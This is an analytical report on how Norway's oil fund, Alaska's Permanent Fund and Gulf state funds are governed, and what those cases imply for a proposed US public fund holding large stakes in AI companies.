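Under the ministry's mandate, the managers' main goal is the highest possible return at an acceptable level of risk. They must also invest responsibly, but only within that goal. The Norwegian government describes the fund as "not a policy tool for pursuing objectives other than long-term saving". That restriction would rule out four of the five goals in Sanders's bill.

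The government appoints the nine regular members of Norges Bank's executive board, the governor for six years and the outside members for four. It formally has more power over appointments than a president would have under Sanders's bill, because it needs neither a list of names nor a vote in parliament. But most Norwegian governments lack a majority in parliament, and a blatantly political appointment could lose them the support they need to pass a budget.

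Parliament can also object after an appointment. In 2020 the board hired Nicolai Tangen, who had founded a hedge fund, to run Norges Bank Investment Management. Members of parliament objected to his conflicts of interest, and he gave up his stake in the hedge fund before he started.

Ministers don't have a say in which shares the managers buy or how they vote, though they have sometimes come close to having one. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the government announced that the fund would sell its Russian shares. In August 2025 the Norwegian press reported that the fund owned part of an Israeli company that services fighter jet engines. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, asked the bank to review its Israeli investments, and the bank began selling some of them within a week. Both cases concerned a whole country rather than a single company, but the managers do respond quickly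 when a minister asks.

The Council on Ethics looks for companies involved in serious wrongdoing, such as forced labor, corruption or war crimes. It has five members, a staff of nine and, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, a budget of 20.3 million kroner, about a millionth of the fund's value. Until November 2025 the council could recommend that the bank exclude a company, which meant selling all of the fund's shares in it and publishing the reasons, but the bank made the final decision.

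### Limits on the fund's power

The fund can invest only abroad, so a minister can't use it to rescue a Norwegian shipyard or reward a business owner who supports the governing party.

The mandate also caps the fund at 10% of the votes in any listed company. This cap hardly matters for the largest companies, because the fund couldn't afford to reach it. At mid-2026 prices, 10% of Nvidia would have cost almost $500 billion, more than a fifth of everything the fund owned.

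The index, a list of investments with a weight for each one, mostly determines the size of each stake. The ministry bases the fund's share index on the FTSE Global All Cap, which covers thousands of companies and gives larger ones more weight. Managers can depart from the index only slightly, so they can't do much to help a friend's company or punish an enemy's. About 97% of the fund's value comes from the oil money the state put in and the return on the ministry's index, according to the Norwegian government.

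The fund acquired its SpaceX shares almost automatically. SpaceX listed on June 12, 2026 and entered the index ten days later, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The Allocation Nobody Made* (2026). Trond Grande, the fund's deputy chief executive, had predicted that the fund "would have to own" SpaceX.

The same rule makes it hard for managers to pull the fund out of an industry that worries them. In August 2026 Tangen warned in a speech that a fall in AI share prices could hit the fund badly. The next day he reported that ten companies, most of them in technology, made up 20% of its value, according to Euronext's *Norway wealth fund posts record $184 billion profit first half 2026*. "It's chips, chips, chips, chips, chips," he said. Changing the index strategy would require a decision by parliament, which normally takes years.

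A spending rule limits what politicians can take out of the fund. Over time, the government may spend only the fund's expected return after inflation, currently 3% a year. That would be about 660 billion kroner at the fund's September value. The government says withdrawals in a normal year should be well below the limit. The money goes into the ordinary budget, so politicians who want some of it for a project have to win a budget debate and gain little by pressuring the fund's managers.

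### The fund's votes at AI companies

Norway's fund owns a little over 1% of most of the large listed companies that develop AI or make chips for it. The table combines figures for June 30, 2026 from The Standard's *Norway wealth fund posts record US$184b profit in H1* and from Universal Asset Owners.

| Company | Value of the stake | Share of the company | Share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $62 billion | 1.28% | Same |
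| Alphabet | $50 billion | 1.17% | 0.52% |
| Microsoft | $35 billion | 1.27% | Same |
| TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips | $34 billion | 1.7% | Same |
| Meta | $17 billion | 1.19% | 0.54% |
| SpaceX | $1.2 billion | 0.05% | 0.01% |

These six stakes were worth about $200 billion, almost 9% of the fund. The fund also held $552 million of SpaceX's bonds, which made it a lender as well as an owner. It can't currently buy shares in OpenAI because its mandate bars most investments in unlisted companies. Anthropic listed only in November, and the fund will probably buy shares in it once the company enters the index, as it did with SpaceX.

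The fund votes at nearly every shareholder meeting it can. In 2025 it voted on 108,325 proposals at 10,873 meetings, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2025*. It followed the company board's recommendation on 94% of the proposals, and at 70% of the meetings it opposed nothing. Since 2021 it has published its votes five days before each meeting, which is one reason it ranks well among state funds for transparency.

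The fund's reasons for opposing a board are often predictable. It wants the chair and the chief executive to be different people, so in 2025 it opposed the chair's election at 339 American companies, about a fifth of those where it voted. It also voted against 315 pay packages worldwide.

The fund published its expectations on AI in August 2023. In *Responsible artificial intelligence*, Tangen and Smith Ihenacho hold boards accountable for how their companies develop and use AI. They want companies to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems, and to have outsiders verify and audit those systems regularly. They also favor comprehensive regulation. The fund shared this view with the boards of 60 of its largest holdings, according to Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says* (2024).

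The expectations contain no deadlines or thresholds, so it would be hard to show that a company had failed to meet them. The fund's list of topics for its 2025 company meetings has no separate line for AI, although it has one for data privacy, with 16 meetings.

At the large technology companies, the fund has mostly lost when it opposed the board:

| Vote | The fund's position | Result |
|---|---|---|
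| Apple, February 2024: a report on the company's use of AI | For | Failed, with 37.5% in favor |
| Tesla, November 2025: pay worth up to $1 trillion for Elon Musk | Against | Passed, with more than 75% in favor |
| Microsoft, December 2025: Satya Nadella as chair as well as chief executive | Against | Shareholders reelected Nadella |
| Microsoft, December 2025: a report on human rights risks in some countries | For | Failed |

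None of these votes was close enough for 1% of the shares to change the result. The fund had also opposed Musk's previous pay package in 2024, which passed too. Musk later turned down a dinner invitation from Tangen, complaining that Tangen had refused him a favor. A manager who answered to a politician might have found it harder to refuse the favor if that politician had other business with Musk.

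In 2026, according to ThePrint, the fund backed five of ten shareholder proposals at Meta and all three at Palantir, which sells data analysis and AI software to armies and companies. The fund's votes had little chance of overruling either company's founders, because Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and Palantir's three founders control just under half at theirs.

Private conversations may achieve more. The fund held 3,198 meetings with companies in 2025. To try to measure whether such meetings work, it studied 59 companies that it had urged to adopt net zero emissions targets. Ten of them, about 17%, adopted targets based on climate science, a higher rate than among similar companies that it hadn't approached. This is encouraging, but the fund ran the study itself, the group was small, and the managers may have approached companies that were already more willing to listen.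 AI companies may also be harder to persuade to delay a new model, because a delay could lose them customers straight away, while a net zero target costs little at first.

The fund is also wary of telling companies what to do. It says that, as a minority shareholder, it doesn't "dictate operational decisions", and it often rejects shareholder proposals as too prescriptive. It might well have opposed the proposal in the earlier example, to delay a model until outside experts had tested it, even though its own expectations for companies include independent checks.

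### The pause in ethical exclusions

For two decades the fund's strongest sanction was to sell a company's shares and publish the reasons. In August 2025 Norges Bank did this to Caterpillar, an American maker of construction machinery, because Israeli authorities used its bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank. The next month the US State Department said it was "very troubled" by the decision, according to Reuters' *Norway pauses wealth fund's ethical divestments*.

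Stoltenberg worried more that the grounds for excluding Caterpillar, which sold bulldozers, might also apply to Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. They also did work for the Israeli government, including cloud computing. In an interview described in Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025), he said the Caterpillar decision had risked setting a "template" for technology holdings worth up to $230 billion, about 11% of the fund.

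On November 4, 2025, parliament voted to suspend ethical exclusions while the government reviewed the rules. The government had proposed the suspension that morning. The vote was 85 to 17 in a parliament of 169 members, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025). The Labor government needed conservative votes because its usual allies on the left opposed the suspension.

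Stoltenberg justified the pause as a way to avoid a forced sale, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules* (2025). But the old rules would not have forced one. They required the bank to exclude makers of certain products, such as tobacco, but let it decide whether to exclude a company for its conduct. The Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025* reports that the bank excluded 88 companies on the council's advice in that period. In seven other cases, the council recommended exclusion but the bank instead placed the company under observation, which is a public warning. The bank could have done the same with Microsoft.

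Cecilie Hellestveit, a lawyer who resigned from the council over the pause, went further. She said the technology holdings were never at risk and that the decision "had no root in reality", according to Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren't at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025). The council's criteria give her some support. In war zones, it considers how important a company's contribution is and whether the company adapted its product specially for the conflict, so providing ordinary cloud services might not be grounds for exclusion. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* described a growing prospect that the council would recommend excluding major technology companies. The bank could have rejected such advice, but it would have had to do so publicly, during a war, and about some of its largest holdings.

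Even if the fund had sold its $230 billion of technology shares, it would not have lost that amount, because it would have used the cash to buy other assets. If the technology shares had then outperformed their replacements by five percentage points in a year, the fund would have missed out on about $11.5 billion, or half a percent of its value. Together, the fund's ethical exclusions since 2006 had lowered the return on its share index by only 0.03 percentage points a year, and the exclusions for bad conduct had slightly raised it. But none of those exclusions had removed several of the world's largest companies at once.

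### The rules since the pause

Under temporary guidelines that took effect on November 7, 2025, the council still investigates companies but can't recommend excluding them, and the bank can't exclude them on ethical grounds. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025), the council instead passes its findings to the bank, which can talk to the company, vote against its board or sell shares within its ordinary investment mandate. Norwegians can see how the fund votes at Microsoft, but the council no longer publishes its findings, so they can't see what it has told the bank about the company.

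The bank made no new decisions on exclusion or observation in the first half of 2026, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *GPFG half-year results 2026*.

In October 2026 a committee led by Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of Norges Bank, proposed permanent rules. The bank would normally try to influence a company first and exclude it only if that failed. The council would assess the risk of wrongdoing but no longer recommend what to do about it, according to *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), an article from NHH, the business school where one of the committee's members teaches. The bank would continue to publish its reasons for excluding a company. Tveitdal (2026), in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, reports that the committee would also let economic considerations override ethical ones. The old guidelines required the council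 to ignore financial considerations.

The committee also wants to let the fund invest in companies that make nuclear weapons for Norway's allies, and this has caused most of the argument. A Green politician called the idea "completely crazy", while the right-wing Progress Party welcomed it, according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026). The government will propose final rules after a public consultation. The temporary guidelines apply until parliament has dealt with the final rules.

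### Parliament's decision and the fund's holdings

In several ways, the pause was democratic control working as it should. An elected parliament changed a general rule in an open vote, without ordering the managers to keep any particular share, and asked for a public review that all parties could criticize. The fund belongs to the Norwegian people, who have an interest in good returns and in not profiting from war crimes, and parliament is the proper place to weigh those interests. Stoltenberg could also cite reasons besides money, including a more dangerous Europe and technology that serves both civilian and military customers.

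But the timing suggests that the holdings strongly influenced parliament. In August, Norges Bank excluded Caterpillar under rules that parliament had unanimously supported in 2021. Less than three months later, when those rules threatened a much larger part of the fund, parliament suspended them within a day, with no time for a public hearing. It probably would not have acted so quickly if the fund had owned only $2 billion of Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet.

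Pressure from abroad also mattered, because more than half of the fund's investments are in the United States. Devdiscourse's *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad* reports that Ida Wolden Bache, the governor of Norges Bank, has said some ways of managing the fund might strengthen confidence at home "while weakening its position and investment opportunities abroad". An American fund would not have to fear a foreign government in the same way, but the companies it owned would know that it depended on them far more than Norway's fund depends on its companies.

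Companies can gain this kind of influence, sometimes called company capture, without lobbying anyone. Norway gave up its strongest sanction to protect stakes of about 1% in companies that it barely regulates. An American government that owned half of each AI company would have a much stronger financial reason to treat them leniently.

### What an American AI fund could copy

Norway doesn't manage its biggest domestic stakes this way. A ministry controls them, including the state's 67% of the oil company Equinor. A separate fund, the Government Pension Fund Norway, invests in Norway and neighboring countries, but it can own at most 15% of a Norwegian company. It held 417 billion kroner at the end of 2025, about a fiftieth as much as the larger fund. Norway's experience therefore offers little evidence about whether managers could stay independent while holding half of their own country's most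 valuable companies.

Several of the limits on Norway's fund would be impossible or pointless for a fund of AI shares. The AI fund would own American companies, with American workers and lobbyists. A cap of 10% would allow the 5% stakes that OpenAI has discussed but not the 50% stakes that Sanders has proposed. Following an index would not help, because the fund would hold whatever shares the companies had given it. Excluding companies would hardly work either. A fund that sold its half of an AI company would depress the share price and lose its votes, and the buyers might care even less about safety.

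The 3% spending rule is easy to write into law but harder to follow with AI shares. Norway's fund collects dividends and interest from thousands of companies and governments and receives new oil money most years. If AI shares paid no dividends, a fund holding them would have to sell about 3% of its holdings every year to spend that amount. After 20 years, a 50% stake would have shrunk to about 27%, unless the company issued new shares to the fund.

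The Norwegian civil servants who draft the fund's mandate keep their jobs when the government changes. An American fund would lack that continuity, because a new president fills about 4,000 posts with political appointees and, after *Slaughter*, could probably replace the fund's commissioners as well.

Agreement between the parties may be the hardest condition to reproduce. Norway's spending rule is a guideline from 2001, not a law, and governments of the left and right have followed it partly because every party that hopes to govern expects to need the money later. An arm's-length AI fund would need agreement on whether to use its votes to slow the companies down, which is where Trump and Sanders differ most. In Norway, support for the fund's ethical rules was unanimous only until the rules threatened its most profitable shares.

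The easiest practice to copy is publishing votes in advance. The quarterly reports in Sanders's bill would appear only after shareholder meetings, but Congress could also require the commission to publish each vote five days before the meeting and explain any vote against the board. If a commissioner had promised a founder a favor, other shareholders and journalists could then object before the meeting.

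## Citizens as beneficiaries: the Alaska Permanent Fund

Norway's fund pays only into the government's budget, while Alaska's oil fund supports the state budget and also pays residents directly. Since 1982 the state has made an equal yearly payment to nearly everyone who has lived there for a full calendar year, including children. Alaskans call this payment a dividend, and Senator Sanders's bill mentions it among the reasons for creating a federal AI fund.

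Alaskans receive a dividend, as shareholders do, but they can't sell their part of the fund or vote the shares it owns. Any power they have over the fund comes through elections. The dividend could add to that power if it made voters watch the fund closely and punish politicians who misused it.

### Protected principal and spendable earnings

Alaskans created the fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution, shortly before oil from the North Slope began to flow. The state had received $900 million for oil leases in 1969, and many residents thought politicians had spent it too quickly. The amendment requires the state to put at least 25% of its mineral royalties and similar income into the fund.

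The fund has two parts. Politicians can't spend the principal, which is mostly oil money and later additions by the legislature, without amending the constitution again. An amendment takes two-thirds of each legislative chamber and a majority of voters. The other part, the earnings reserve, holds what the fund has made from its investments. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases 2025 Annual Report* quotes the board's chair, Jason Brune, warning that a simple majority of the legislature can spend the reserve.

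On June 30, 2026, the fund held $91.9 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (2026), the state body that manages it. The principal was $59.4 billion, plus $14.4 billion in unrealized gains, which are increases in the value of investments the fund hasn't sold. The reserve made up the remaining $18.1 billion.

Alaska's constitution protects the principal's dollar value but not its purchasing power. State law provides for yearly transfers from the reserve to keep the principal up with inflation, but the legislature has to approve them. Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion and none of it went into* (2026) reports that the legislature made no such transfer for the second year in a row. At 3% inflation, the $59.4 billion principal loses about $1.8 billion in purchasing power in a year. The money that would have offset this loss is still in the reserve, which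 the legislature can spend by a simple majority.

### Six trustees and one governor

The governor appoints all six of the fund's trustees, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment* (2025). Two must be the revenue commissioner and the head of another state department. The other four come from the public, need experience in finance or business, and serve staggered four-year terms. The governor can dismiss these four only for cause and must give the reason in writing. The state law on removal, reproduced in Justia's *2018 Alaska Statutes* (2018), does not give the two department heads this protection.

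The board needs four votes to act. A new governor can fill the two department seats immediately, and one public seat usually opens each year, so the governor can normally appoint a majority within two years. By 2025 Mike Dunleavy, who became governor in December 2018, had appointed all six trustees.

The legislature doesn't confirm the four public trustees. Cole, an Alaskan journalist, traces this in *One person has far too much power over the Permanent Fund* to a 1976 ruling by the state supreme court, which successive attorneys general have read as forbidding confirmation for such boards. Representative Sarah Vance introduced a bill in 2026 to require confirmation for these trustees. Cole supports the idea but predicted that the bill would fail. Formally, Alaska's governor has a freer choice than a president would have under Sanders's bill.

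Outside managers vote the fund's shares, and their contracts require them to vote for the best financial return. To change those votes, an Alaskan worried about safety at an AI company would have to help elect a governor whose trustees would rewrite the contracts.

### The governor's cut in 2016

For more than three decades, a formula in state law determined the payment. The corporation took 21% of the fund's net income over the previous five years and set aside half of the result, which the state divided among eligible residents.

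By 2016 oil prices had collapsed and the state had a deficit of several billion dollars. The legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for the payments, in line with the formula. Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut this to $695.65 million, so each resident received $1,022, about half what they had expected. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters majority but never voted on it.

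State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. Under the state constitution, the fund's income goes into the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". They argued that the payment formula was such a law, so the money moved automatically every year and the governor had nothing to veto.

The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). Alaska's constitution forbids "dedicating" revenue, or reserving it in advance for one purpose, because its drafters wanted legislators to weigh all spending against other needs every year. The 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund. The justices found no sign that legislators or voters had meant to make another exception for money coming out, and held that the payment "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

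Residents therefore had no legal right to the amount set by the formula. Voters could still object, and the cut probably contributed to Walker's unpopularity. He dropped his reelection campaign in 2018, and Dunleavy won after promising to pay the full amount. But the legislature was unwilling to spend that much, and the 2020 payment was $992.

The old formula would pay Alaskans far more than the state does now. In 2026 nearly 600,000 Alaskans were due $1,000 each plus $200 for energy costs, according to Newsroom America. The fund's net income under the formula was $5.9 billion in the 2025 budget year, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, and about $8.2 billion in 2026. Even if the fund had earned nothing in the three years before 2025, the formula would have given each recipient almost $2,500.

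### Paying for schools from the same fund

In 2018 the legislature started to use the fund to pay for public services as well. A new law set a yearly withdrawal of 5% of the fund's average value over the first five of the previous six budget years. This money now provides more than 55% of the state's general revenue. Alaska has no state income tax or sales tax.

The withdrawal for the current budget year is $4.0 billion. The $1,000 payments cost about $600 million, or 15% of that, and most of the rest pays for services such as schools and health care. Returning to the old formula would take at least another $880 million a year from those services.

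The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026) puts payments to residents under the old system at $24.4 billion over 36 years. In the seven and a half years after the change, the state withdrew $26.4 billion for residents and services combined.

### The dismissal of the fund's chief executive

In December 2021 the trustees voted five to one to dismiss Angela Rodell, who had run the corporation since 2015 and had recently overseen record returns. They gave her no reason and told the public only that they wanted a new leader for the fund's next stage. Rodell called it "political retribution" for opposing Dunleavy's plan to withdraw more from the fund than the 5% rule allowed, according to the Wrangell Sentinel's *Investigation finds Permanent Fund firing process 'deficient' but legal* (2022).

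A legislative committee hired a law firm to investigate, and the firm questioned all six trustees under oath. *Report of Investigation Regarding Termination of Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation Executive Director* (Trickey, Slottee and Scully, 2022) found no credible evidence that Governor Dunleavy or his staff had directed the decision to fire Rodell or tried to influence it. The board's chair had told Dunleavy about concerns with Rodell's work, and Dunleavy had replied that any decision was up to the trustees.

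The investigators were more critical of how the trustees had judged Rodell. The revenue commissioner, a member of Dunleavy's cabinet, ran a staff survey and wrote the summary, which included almost all the negative comments but only some of the positive ones. The summary also left out that Rodell's scores had improved since the previous year. Some trustees accused Rodell of manipulating the board, but under oath none could describe a time she had misled them. The trustees had other grounds, including low scores from the investment staff, whom they feared losing. The investigators concluded that a loss of confidence was legally sufficient to dismiss her.

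Politics still played a part. During a budget dispute in June 2021, Rodell issued a press release about how a government shutdown would hurt the fund. Two trustees cited it as a reason for dismissing her, although the board had not complained about a similar release in 2017. In August, just after Dunleavy's budget director had been unable to tell legislators how much would remain in the earnings reserve, she posted on Twitter that the governor's budget bill would use $3 billion of the $9.3 billion available there. The governor's staff complained to the revenue commissioner, who passed the complaint on to Rodell.

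Trickey and colleagues describe the corporation as "enmeshed in politics by virtue of its structure and purpose". Even without an order from the governor, the next chief executive would have good reason to hesitate before publishing a figure that embarrassed the governor. The payment to citizens did little to protect Rodell. Dunleavy wanted the extra money partly to fund larger payments, so residents who cared most about their next check had a reason to side with him.

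Bill Moran, the only trustee who had voted to keep Rodell, retired the following year. Dunleavy gave Moran's seat to Ellie Rubenstein, an investor, according to the Anchorage Daily News article *Alaska Gov. Dunleavy appoints investor from prominent family to Permanent Fund board* (2022).

The investigators had urged the trustees to follow their own rules for evaluating the chief executive. Minutes published by the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (2024) show a board committee in November 2023 considering the option of replacing the written review with a spoken one behind closed doors, to keep personnel records confidential. A spoken review would leave much less for a future investigation to examine.

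### Favors and local projects

In 2024, leaked emails showed that some of the corporation's staff were worried about meetings Rubenstein had arranged between them and her business associates. The emails contained no finding that she had broken any rule, and she has since left the board. Trustees must disclose any stake they own in a company the fund invests in, but it is harder to write a rule about introductions. Staff may also find it difficult to turn down a meeting one of their bosses has arranged.

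Since the fund began, some Alaskans have wanted it to invest in local businesses. The legislature decided against a development bank and told the trustees to seek the best return, but state law still requires them to choose an Alaskan investment over an equally good one elsewhere. It is rarely clear that two investments are equally good, so the rule leaves room for lobbying.

Around 2019 the corporation committed $200 million, roughly 0.3% of the fund, to a program for investing in Alaska through outside managers. One manager bought a stake in Peter Pan Seafood, a fish processor that went into receivership in 2024, though fish processors also fail for reasons unrelated to in-state investing. A federal AI fund could face much greater pressure to favor particular places, because members of Congress would have views on where its companies should build data centers.

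### What voters defended

People who favor citizen payments often argue that the payments protect the fund, since anyone who expects a check has a reason to stop politicians from raiding it. The best evidence is a 1999 vote. Oil had fallen as low as $9 a barrel, and the state asked residents whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on government. The governor and many other officials campaigned for a yes, and their side spent far more money, but about 84% of voters said no.

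That result shows the payment can mobilize voters, but it doesn't prove that the payment saved the principal. The constitution had protected the principal for six years before anyone received a payment, and the 1999 question was only about earnings. In 2018 the legislature started spending those earnings on public services without asking voters again. The payment also gives residents a reason to want larger withdrawals now, which could leave less for later generations.

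The trustees want to merge the two parts of the fund and add a limit on withdrawals to the constitution, so that a simple majority could no longer empty the reserve. Brune said that all four public trustees and the fund's outside advisers considered this the most urgent reform (Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, 2025). Townsend (2022), in *Is it time for a more independent Permanent Fund board of trustees*, suggested using such an amendment to give the legislature a say over who becomes a trustee.

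Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, who won the 2026 election for governor, also plans to seek an amendment on the fund. In *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment*, Keithley (2026) objects that merging the fund's two parts would protect the government's revenue, but would protect families only if the amendment also guaranteed the payment. Legislators may be reluctant to guarantee it, because that would leave less to spend on everything else.

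### The payout in Sanders's bill

Citizens would have no more direct power over Sanders's fund than Alaskans have over theirs.

| Power | Shareholder in a company | Resident of Alaska | Citizen under Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote the shares | Yes, if they carry votes | No, outside managers do | No, the commission does |
| Choose who is in charge | Elects directors | Elects the governor, who appoints trustees | Elects the president and Congress, who choose commissioners |
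| Insist on a payment | No, directors decide | No, the legislature and governor decide | No, Congress decides |
| Sell the stake | Yes | No | No |

The 5% a year that the U.S. Senate bill would authorize comes to about $350 billion before running costs, if the fund holds the $7 trillion that Sanders's office projects. That is roughly $1,000 for each American, the same as Alaska's payment in 2025.

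An authorization only permits Congress to spend, so Congress would have to pass another law before anyone received money. It could pay out less than 5%, just as Alaska's politicians have paid less than their formula provides. It could also make no direct payments, because the bill lets it use the money for health care, education, housing and the environment.

Congress could give citizens a stronger claim to payments than Alaskans have. The US Constitution doesn't forbid dedicating revenue to one purpose, and Social Security pays pensions under a standing law, without a new vote every year. Sanders's bill could authorize its payments in the same way. Protecting the principal in the constitution, as Alaska does, would be harder because three-quarters of the states must approve an amendment to the US Constitution. Without an amendment, a later Congress could spend the whole fund by passing an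 ordinary law.

The payments would also be much less steady than Alaska's withdrawals. The bill bases each payment on the fund's average value during the same year, so if AI share prices halved and stayed there, the payment would soon fall from $1,000 to $500. Under Alaska's rule, the same fall would not affect the next year's withdrawal and would reduce the one after that by a tenth.

### Where $350 billion would come from

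The bill says that no payout "shall require" the fund to sell its shares, but it doesn't forbid sales. Alaska's managers raise cash by selling investments that have gone up in value, and the state can spend those gains. An AI fund that followed Alaska's rules but never sold its shares would have almost nothing to spend beyond company dividends, however high the share prices rose.

Because the fund would own half of each company, it would receive half of every dividend. To collect $350 billion a year, it would need the companies to pay out $700 billion. If the fund's half were worth $7 trillion, the companies would be worth $14 trillion in total, so they would have to pay out 5% of their value every year.

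| Company dividends, as a share of company value | Total paid by the companies | The fund's half | Payment per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $70 billion | $35 billion | About $100 |
| 1% | $140 billion | $70 billion | About $200 |
| 2% | $280 billion | $140 billion | About $400 |
| 5% | $700 billion | $350 billion | About $1,000 |

The companies now pay far less than that. In their 2025 financial years, Microsoft paid its shareholders about $24 billion, Alphabet $10 billion, Meta $5 billion and Nvidia $1 billion, while OpenAI and Anthropic paid no dividends. Half of that $40 billion would give each American less than $60. The comparison is rough because it includes businesses that the bill would split off from AI and leaves out other companies that the levy would cover. Even if the true total were three times as high, the payment would be under $200.

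Most of these companies couldn't pay out 5% of their value each year from profits. A company valued at more than 20 times its annual profit earns less than 5% of its value in a year, and fast-growing technology companies are often valued above that level. At its offer price, Anthropic would have to pay out about $70 billion a year.

If people came to expect $1,000 a year, politicians would press the commission to get more cash out of the companies, and the commission's representatives on their boards could vote for higher dividends. The companies would then have to borrow, raise prices or spend less. Buying fewer chips would slow AI development, which some of the bill's supporters might welcome. But directors might cut safety research first, because it brings in little revenue, or release a profitable model before testing it properly. The fund would then give the companies a reason to take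 more risks, even though Sanders designed it partly to promote public safety.

If the commission sold 5% of its shares each year instead, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years. The fund could pay citizens $1,000 a year or keep half the votes, but it probably couldn't do both for long unless AI companies become far more profitable.

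## Funds run by rulers: Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Members of the ruling families chair the funds in Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, whereas politicians in Norway and Alaska write the fund's rules or appoint the people who run it. The Gulf funds began buying shares in the leading AI developers in 2024, before the current American proposals, so they show what a government can get from AI shares when the people who govern also run the fund.

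### The chairs and their other offices

| Fund | Chair | The chair's other offices | Who can overrule the chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed | Deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi; national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | His brother Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, ruler of Abu Dhabi and UAE president |
| Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund | Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed | UAE vice president and deputy prime minister | Sheikh Mohamed, who is also his brother |
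| Saudi Public Investment Fund (PIF), and its AI company, Humain | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman | Prime minister; chair of the council that supervises PIF | His father, King Salman |
| Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | Sheikh Bandar bin Mohammed | Governor of the central bank | The emir, Sheikh Tamim |

The National's *Abu Dhabi reviews performance of sovereign wealth funds amid global economic shifts* (2026) gives Tahnoon's two government titles, but he also has several business roles, including chairman of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), which manages about $1 trillion, and of G42, an Emirati AI company that founded MGX with Mubadala. He can therefore influence whether Abu Dhabi buys shares in OpenAI, whether G42 builds OpenAI a data center, and what the UAE offers Washington on security.

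The Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs supervises Abu Dhabi's funds. The ruler chairs the council, which approves the funds' strategies and monitors their performance, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. Fund boards draft those strategies and approve their own annual plans. But the council's first members included the chair of one fund and the top executives of two others, according to The National's *New council chaired by Sheikh Khalifa*.

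In June 2026 a committee of the council reviewed the first-quarter results of ADIA, Mubadala, the state oil company and a newer fund called L'IMAD. The Abu Dhabi Media Office (2026) reports that Tahnoon, ADIA's chair, led the meeting. The chairs and chief executives of Mubadala and L'IMAD attended, as did the oil company's chief executive, so leaders of the organisations under review did much of the reviewing.

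Saudi Arabia's fund employs professionals to screen investments, but the crown prince's board can ignore them. In 2021 a screening panel advised against putting $2 billion into a new private equity firm run by Jared Kushner, Donald Trump's son-in-law, partly because the firm was inexperienced. The board approved the investment days later, the New York Times reported in 2022.

PIF has also described its independence differently to different audiences. When it led the purchase of the English football club Newcastle United in 2021, the Premier League said it had received legally binding assurances that the Saudi state would not control the club. In a 2023 dispute over golf, PIF's lawyers claimed immunity in an American court, arguing that the fund was an instrument of the Saudi state and that its governor was a serving minister.

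Qatar's emir appoints the board of the country's fund, and its chair, Sheikh Bandar, belongs to the ruling family. The arrangement looks more conventional because Sheikh Bandar is a central banker. He took over in 2023 from the foreign minister, who gave up the chair when he became prime minister.

### Abu Dhabi's reorganization in January 2026

On January 30, 2026, the Supreme Council put a fund called ADQ under L'IMAD (Aletihad, *Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs issues resolution*, 2026). ADQ had $263 billion, almost three times as much as Alaska's fund, and owned the airline Etihad and the country's nuclear power company. Tahnoon had chaired ADQ (Semafor, *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle*, 2026). The new chair was Crown Prince Khaled bin Mohamed, the president's eldest son (Fortune, 2026).

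The Supreme Council also chose L'IMAD's board. It made Jassem Al Zaabi chief executive and gave a seat to Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala (Varghese, *Abu Dhabi names board for new sovereign investment firm L’IMAD*). Both men also attend MGX's board meetings.

Tahnoon kept MGX and ADIA, so the emirate's main AI holdings stayed with him. ADQ's chief executive left the day before the merger to run Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment manager that owns a stake in OpenAI. Semafor notes that Lunate's two main early backers, one of them ADQ, were connected to Tahnoon.

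The ruler can evidently transfer control of a very large fund from his brother to his son with one resolution. This power is a check on any fund's chair, but only the ruler can use it. No parliament or court had to approve the transfer, and citizens had no vote on it.

### Stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

Most of the amounts below are totals for all investors in a funding round, because the funds rarely publish how much they invested themselves. The 2026 figures for MGX come from Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) and Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026).

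| Date | Fund | Company | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Mubadala | Anthropic | About $500 million of shares from FTX, a bankrupt crypto exchange |
| October 2024 | MGX | OpenAI | Part of a $6.6 billion round |
| December 2024 | MGX and QIA | xAI | Part of a $6 billion round |
| September 2025 | QIA | Anthropic | Part of a $13 billion round |
| January 2026 | MGX, QIA and Humain | xAI | Part of a $20 billion round, including $3 billion from Humain |
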